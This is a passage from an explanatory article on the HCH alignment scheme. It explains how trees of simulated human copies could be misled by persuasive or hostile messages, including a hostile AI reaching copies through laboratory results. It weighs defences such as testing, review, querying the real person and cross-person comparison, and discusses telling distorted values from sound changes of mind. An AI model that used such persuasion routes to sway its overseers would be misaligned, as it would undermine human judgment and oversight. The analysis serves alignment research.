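Testing lowers the probability that a copy passes on a false claim. In the model where one persuasive answer is enough, an idea with *b* = 5 and τ = 0.4 spreads because *b*τ is 2. Suppose copies test the idea 60 per cent of the time before repeating it, and a test exposes it 90 per cent of the time. Testing then prevents 54 per cent of repetitions, *b*τ falls to 0.92, and the idea stays rare. If copies test only half the time, *b*τ is 1.1 and the idea still spreads.

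Many important claims couldn't be tested this way. A leaf could check the price of rails with a supplier today, but nobody can find out whether the tram will go over budget until the city has built it. No experiment can show how much money a quiet street is worth. Wentworth also expected copies to avoid tests that might prove them wrong, so a parent might have to give the test to a copy who hasn't seen the claim's supporting argument.

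A real laboratory also works much more slowly than a simulated person. If each of the 1.1 billion copies in the tree with ten queries per copy needed one hour in the same laboratory, the work would take more than 100,000 years. The copies would have to share a small number of results, so one faulty measurement could mislead many branches at once. Every result is a message from outside, and a hostile AI with access to the laboratory could use these messages to reach the copies.

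### Asking the real person

In the remaining proposal, which the commenter who argued with Steiner preferred, a trained imitation would query the real person whenever its prediction of what that person would do is uncertain.

In one theoretical version, the imitation keeps several hypotheses about how the person behaves. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis gives it, and asks the person the rest of the time. Suppose a leaf sends a warning about forged figures, and three hypotheses put the chance that the person would pass it on at 20, 30 and 70 per cent. The chances of dropping it are then 80, 70 and 30 per cent. The imitation passes the warning on 20 per cent of the time, drops it 30 per cent of the time and asks the person the other 50 per cent. For this version, researchers could put an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely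 if the person had been in charge throughout.

This method would catch many flaws that come from inexact imitation, such as trusting anything laid out like an official report. But it would preserve the person's own weaknesses. If all three hypotheses give a 70 per cent chance that the person would pass the warning on, the imitation passes it on 70 per cent of the time without asking anyone.

This design also depends on at least one hypothesis being both harmless and accurate, which may require running many of them. Running a hundred hypotheses takes about a hundred times as much computation as running one. A critic described a case in which all the hypotheses but one make the same disastrous prediction at some unknown moment. The imitation then can't safely ignore even one hypothesis that disagrees, so many bad hypotheses could each force it to ask the person a question before it rules them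 out. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, sketched a solution under simplifying assumptions, including that the imitation has only two possible actions.

Even if the tree with 1.1 billion copies consulted the real person for only one copy in a million, the person would have to answer about 1,100 questions, which would take three years at one day each. These would also be the strangest messages in the tree, and nobody knows how the person would react to them. If the person fell for a harmful message, they would remember it while answering later questions, whereas a simulated copy disappears after answering.

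Another commenter suggested a design that would need less human help. The model would answer familiar questions at once, pass less familiar ones to further copies, and refuse any it couldn't understand. The answers to unfamiliar questions would become training data. This might stop bizarre messages, but a false claim about tram budgets would look familiar and could still get through.

### Work since 2025

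No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested security amplification or meta-execution in a tree of copies. A forum user who searched LessWrong for the two terms found one passing mention in three years and asked why interest had faded. Someone replied that both amount to building a bureaucracy from well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

The underlying idea came up again in a more recent discussion about handing alignment research over to AI. One participant imagined simulated researchers who each have three months and consult copies of themselves to match what one researcher could do in six. A critic argued that some work has to happen in sequence, that short messages between copies would lose too much, and that Ought's trials had already shown that such arrangements don't work. The participant conceded that the scheme was probably very inefficient,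 but said they had meant it only as an illustration and expected AI systems to find better methods.

Asking for help when unsure is an active research topic in robotics. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a robot controller that can act, ask what the user meant, or ask a person to correct its movements. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a model's confidence into a guarantee about how often it will be right. In simulations and on real robots, the controller could tell when to do each, and it learned from the corrections. But asking takes human effort, which Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, call a significant bottleneck for machines that learn by imitating a teacher interactively, a much simpler setting than HCH. Knowing when to ask is also easier for a robot that is unsure how to grasp a cup than for a copy who has read a misleading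 argument, because the argument may have made the copy more confident.

Combining the designs would cover more routes, but they can conflict. A team needs long discussions, which low-bandwidth oversight rules out, and an experimental result rarely fits into ten words. Yudkowsky made a broader complaint in the critique that the research institute MIRI published. He wrote that Christiano's replies often answered a particular objection but seemed to make other difficulties worse, and he could not see one concrete arrangement in which the whole scheme would work.

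| Design | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions, sent out together | Echoes between branches | Copies can't adapt later questions to earlier answers. |
| Low-bandwidth oversight | Long or complicated arguments | Copies lose skills that need the whole message. |
| Meta-execution | Phrases and arguments that work only when someone reads them whole | The tree needs many more steps, and the method can't work on its own. |
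| Reliability amplification | Chance failures of single copies | It takes at least three copies per answer, with less time to think. |
| A team or a mix of people | Ideas that appeal to one person's weaknesses | The tree no longer has one set of values. |
| Tests against the world | False claims that a test can refute | Tests are slow and let in messages from outside. |
| Asking the real person | Flaws from inexact imitation | The person spends years answering and reads the strangest messages. |

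## How can a distorted value be told from a change of mind for good reasons?

Suppose that a foundation asks a tree how much people who will live in a thousand years matter, compared with people alive today. The person in the tree has always cared about future people, but more about the living. The root answers, with great confidence, that the foundation should stop helping the living except where this also benefits the distant future. (The foundation and the answer are fictional.)

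The copies could have arrived at this answer in different ways. Perhaps a leaf pointed out that an engineer shouldn't build a bridge that will collapse in a century, even if its victims haven't been born yet. Other copies looked for a reason to treat those victims differently, found none, and followed the principle further than the person ever had. Or perhaps a leaf wrote a moving paragraph about trillions of children waiting to be born, and nobody who read it could bear to leave it out. In either case, the root might write the same answer and be equally sincere.

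An idea's arrival at the root proves little about whether it is a distortion, because good ideas spread too. Most people who came to believe that slavery was wrong learned this from others, and a tree that blocked every such message would preserve all the moral mistakes of the person who was copied. If sound arguments reach the root 30 per cent of the time and unsound ones 10 per cent, an argument's arrival triples the odds that it is sound. For claims about tram costs, the city could estimate these two rates by recording which claims later proved right. Nobody can keep such a record for claims about the value of future people, because no later event will show who was right. Evidence can settle only the factual parts of that question, such as how many people are likely to live.

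### Approving of how one was persuaded

Christiano proposed a test for arguments made by minds more capable than any human, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Some of these arguments might be "unreasonably compelling", meaning they would convince people without giving them a good reason to change their minds. In the extreme case, they could persuade someone of almost any position.

Suppose a reliable friend tells a woman that she will hear an argument, judge it correctly, and come to believe X. She can then accept X without hearing the argument. Christiano concluded that an evaluation seems incorrect if someone who fully understood how it worked would not think it should have persuaded them.

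In the foundation's case, the root might get a record of how the copies reached their answer. One copy accepted that a death in a hundred years is as bad as a death today. Another multiplied this by an estimate of the number of future people. A third doubted the estimate until it read the paragraph about the children. A reader may approve of the first two steps but object to the third, because the paragraph contained no evidence about the estimate. The test would reveal this mistake even though nobody knows how much future people matter.

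Christiano thought that if the argument still seemed convincing after this review, either a single step might contain something misleading, or the reviewer might be wrong to think that these steps should have convinced anyone. In the first case, copies could divide the misleading step further, as in security amplification.

The second possibility led him to a hard case, an argument that convinces a person, convinces them again when they review how they evaluated it, and convinces them again at every further level of review. More reviewing would never remove such an argument, so however often the designers repeated security amplification, misleading the tree would never be harder than finding one.

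Christiano could imagine a plainly wrong argument with this property, but he found it very hard to construct a plausible example. He also thought that passing every level of review was a strong sign that the argument is "convincing for endorsed reasons", so he was unsure whether to call it unreasonable. If the person can follow every step to the foundation's answer and approves of each one, it is hard to say what is wrong with the answer, except that it is surprising.

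### Reviewers with the same blind spot

One objection is that the reviewers are copies too. Suppose the person treats any sufficiently large number as decisive. One copy reads that trillions of future people may be at stake and stops considering anything else. The reviewing copy finds that reason convincing, and so does the copy who reviews the review. If the large number shouldn't be decisive, this would be an everyday version of Christiano's hard case, but whether it should be is part of what the foundation wanted to know.

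Reviews can still remove many errors. Suppose that of 100 surprising answers, 60 are sound, 30 each come from a lapse by a single copy, and 10 come from a blind spot that all copies share. Each review passes every sound answer, catches nine in ten of the lapses, and misses every error from the blind spot. The first review reduces the unsound share of the remaining answers from 40 per cent to 18 per cent, but further reviews cannot bring it below 14 per cent.

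Surviving a check isn't enough, as a scene quoted at the start of Steiner's post on attractors illustrates. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction, Harry can send notes back in time. He wants to find the two prime factors of 181,429, so he plans to send back whatever numbers he receives if they are right and to change them otherwise. The only consistent history should then be one in which the note contains the factors. Instead, the note he gets reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" in shaky handwriting, and he writes the same words and sends them back. The message is stable, but it isn't the answer. An argument that every reviewer approves could be stable for a similarly bad reason.

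A reviewer's judgment also depends on whether they have already been won over. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who learns that the book would convert them too may see it as brainwashing before reading it, but would see it as a more compelling vision of life afterwards. Carlsmith writes that "self-ratification is too cheap", since someone who can brainwash a person can probably also make them see the process as enlightenment.

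That is a reason to have the foundation's answer reviewed by copies who haven't read the paragraph about the children. But these copies still have the person's old opinions, and might reject a sound argument because they haven't worked through it. To fully understand how the others were persuaded, they may have to read the paragraph, and then it can persuade them too.

Carlsmith considers another criterion, which came up in a discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its content, that counts against it. The foundation could test for this by having a leaf write an equally moving paragraph about the neglected poor of today. If copies who read only that version become just as sure of the opposite conclusion, they were probably responding to the writing. However, people also become attached to whatever town they grew up in, and few would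 call that a distortion. Some misleading messages would also pass the test because they work only with their particular content. The argument from trillions of future people may be one of them, since nobody can put an equally large number on the other side.

### Philosophical luck

A person who suspects they have blind spots could ask copies to look for arguments that might change their mind. But as Steiner warned, attractors would then be the replies most likely to reach the root.

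The depth of the tree affects what share of the mind-changing arguments reaching the root are sound, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that, among the mind-changing arguments that leaves find, sound ones are twelve times as common as distorted ones. At each level, copies pass on 70 per cent of the sound arguments, which tend to be long and full of qualifications, and 90 per cent of the distorted ones. After three levels, sound arguments still outnumber distorted ones by almost six to one, but after ten there are about equally many of each. If copies passed on sound arguments more often than distorted ones, the share of sound arguments would rise with depth instead. The root can't tell from the arguments it receives whether the copies below it favour sound arguments or distorted ones.

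The outcome therefore depends on what Steiner called philosophical luck. A person whose habits of thought lead them to find good arguments convincing may get a good answer, but extra copies won't help someone inclined to accept bad ones. Even the date of the copying could matter. Someone copied a week after the birth of a grandchild might be moved by the case for future people, while the same person copied after a month in a refugee camp might find it heartless.

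### Asking the question again

The foundation could test whether the answer depends on how it words the question. Christiano suggested giving copies many random variants of an input to avoid problems with any one wording. Some trees might get the question "How much less do future people matter?" and others "What would people in a thousand years want us to have done?" If both lead to the same answer, neither wording alone produced it, but being too easily swayed by large numbers could still distort both answers. If the answers differ, one wording may have misled the copies, or the person may have no settled view. The questions also differ slightly in meaning, so both answers could be right.

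Changing the order in which copies meet the arguments has similar limits. Carlsmith points out that people often acquire values through chance events, such as falling in love with someone who admires the Stoics. He thinks the order could still matter for an idealised person who eventually learns everything. Five arguments can come in 120 orders. If 80 lead to the foundation's surprising answer and 40 to the person's old view, the person's opinion is easily swayed, but the split doesn't show which view is mistaken, because no order is the correct one.

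A more independent test is to build trees on different people and see whether the same argument persuades them all. Suppose a sound argument persuades each person with probability 0.8. Most distorted arguments persuade each person with probability 0.1, independently of the others. But one distorted argument in ten exploits a weakness that nearly everyone has, and persuades each person with probability 0.8. The table shows how much persuading every tree raises the odds that an argument is sound, with and without these widely persuasive distortions.

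| Trees persuaded | Odds multiplied by, if no distorted argument is widely persuasive | Odds multiplied by, if one in ten is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 64 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 512 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 10.0 |

In the last column, the factor cannot exceed 10, however many trees agree. After two or three people, learning how common shared human weaknesses are would be more useful than adding another person.

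Philosophers disagree in a similar way about what moral agreement proves. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines Michael Smith's argument that the tendency of moral debate to end in agreement is evidence that moral questions have objectively right answers. The paper offers possible explanations of the agreement that don't involve objective moral facts. For example, people might agree because they have the same psychology or because their societies reward the same views.

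Disagreement between trees is no easier to interpret. Suppose a second tree, built on someone who believes that people owe most to those they have ties with, rejects the foundation's answer. A distorted argument may have misled the first tree, or the two people may just have different values. Preferring vanilla ice cream to chocolate isn't a mistake, but people dispute whether caring more about the living is a similar sort of preference. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that if there are no objective moral facts, people with different starting points are unlikely to converge on the specific values that a very good future would need. On that view, the two trees could disagree just as much after careful reflection.

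The foundation could also warn the copies in a tree that arguments about huge numbers of future people may persuade them without good reason. Suppose the share of copies who accept such an argument then falls from 60 to 20 per cent. The warning may have exposed a trick, or it may have made copies wary of a sound argument. Experimenters could measure how warnings affect arguments about facts, where they know which ones are sound. If warnings cut belief in false claims by two thirds but hardly affected belief in true ones, the fall to 20 per cent would be evidence against the argument. This comparison assumes that warnings affect arguments about values in the same way, which nobody can check. If copies still accept the argument despite the warning, it may be sound or just too persuasive to resist.

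Each copy also has some ability to notice that something is wrong. Dai worried that people may behave sensibly only in a small range of situations and badly outside it. Another researcher replied that careful reasoning should help people notice when their quick judgments are unreliable. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But both can be wrong in the same direction, a person can trust one so strongly that they ignore the other, and it isn't clear what someone who is confused about their values can safely do. A copy who feels uneasy about abandoning the living might be noticing a flaw in the argument, or might only be reluctant to give up a habit.

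Dai thought that a rigorous assurance would require a deep understanding of metaphilosophy, the study of what makes philosophical reasoning good. He could imagine this knowledge taking two forms. One was a set of instructions for people to follow, but ordinary language is imprecise and people have unknown weaknesses. The other was a set of rules for handling philosophical problems in a formal language, which seemed far beyond current knowledge. He didn't rule out an approach that nobody has foreseen.

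### If reflection has no single correct outcome

Carlsmith doubts that questions like the foundation's always have a right answer. He examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. HCH can serve as such an idealisation, since Christiano offered it as an account of a person's considered judgment. Someone who defined their values as whatever the tree concluded could not say that it had got them wrong.

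It is hard to choose which idealised version of oneself to trust. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with all the relevant information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants a world filled with tiny, mirror-like machines that compute something the present Joe can't understand, and insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He may have seen something precious, or his values may have become distorted. The present Joe can't find out by asking what he would think with full information, because galaxy Joe already has full information.

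Letting people choose their own procedure for reflection doesn't help much. They may be torn about how they want to reflect, or make mistakes about it, and asking their idealised selves to choose is circular. Any stopping point also seems arbitrary. Carlsmith asks why the standard should be ten copies thinking for a thousand years rather than a hundred copies, or a billion years. A tree has the same problem. If a tree five levels deep favours the living and one ten levels deep favours the distant future, nothing in the definition of HCH makes either depth the correct one.

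Carlsmith allows that different procedures might agree, and that even partial agreement could be useful. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its resources on eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if his idealised selves disagreed about much else. He also says he hasn't fully worked out his position. Moral realists believe in objective moral facts, so they would call a value distorted if it departs from those facts. That definition is clear, but it doesn't give the copies a new way to detect distortion.

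Without such facts, "distortion" can still mean several things. A value can rest on a factual mistake. One of Carlsmith's characters, for example, wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is an unconscious robot. The foundation's answer would be distorted in this sense if the copies had greatly overestimated the number of future people. An answer could also count as distorted if almost every reasonable way of reflecting led away from it, or if the person would reject it by their own standards once they saw how the tree had reached it. In that last sense, Christiano's test defines what a distortion is, but people might answer it differently before and after the argument has persuaded them.

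Even if the foundation's answer isn't distorted in any of these senses, the person might not have to accept it. The estimate could be reasonable, some trees could agree and others not, and the person could be unsure what to think of the record. Carlsmith would treat the trees as candidate advisers and let the person decide how far to follow them.

The risk of following the copies' conclusions depends on how settled a person's values already are. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* distinguishes having under-defined values from deferring to what one would conclude after moral reflection. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that people with under-defined values mostly stand to gain from deferring, while people with firm convictions could lose something they think worth fighting for. Someone who has never thought about future people would lose little by adopting the tree's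 answer, but someone who has spent thirty years helping the poor would be giving up that commitment for a conclusion that a slightly deeper tree might reverse.
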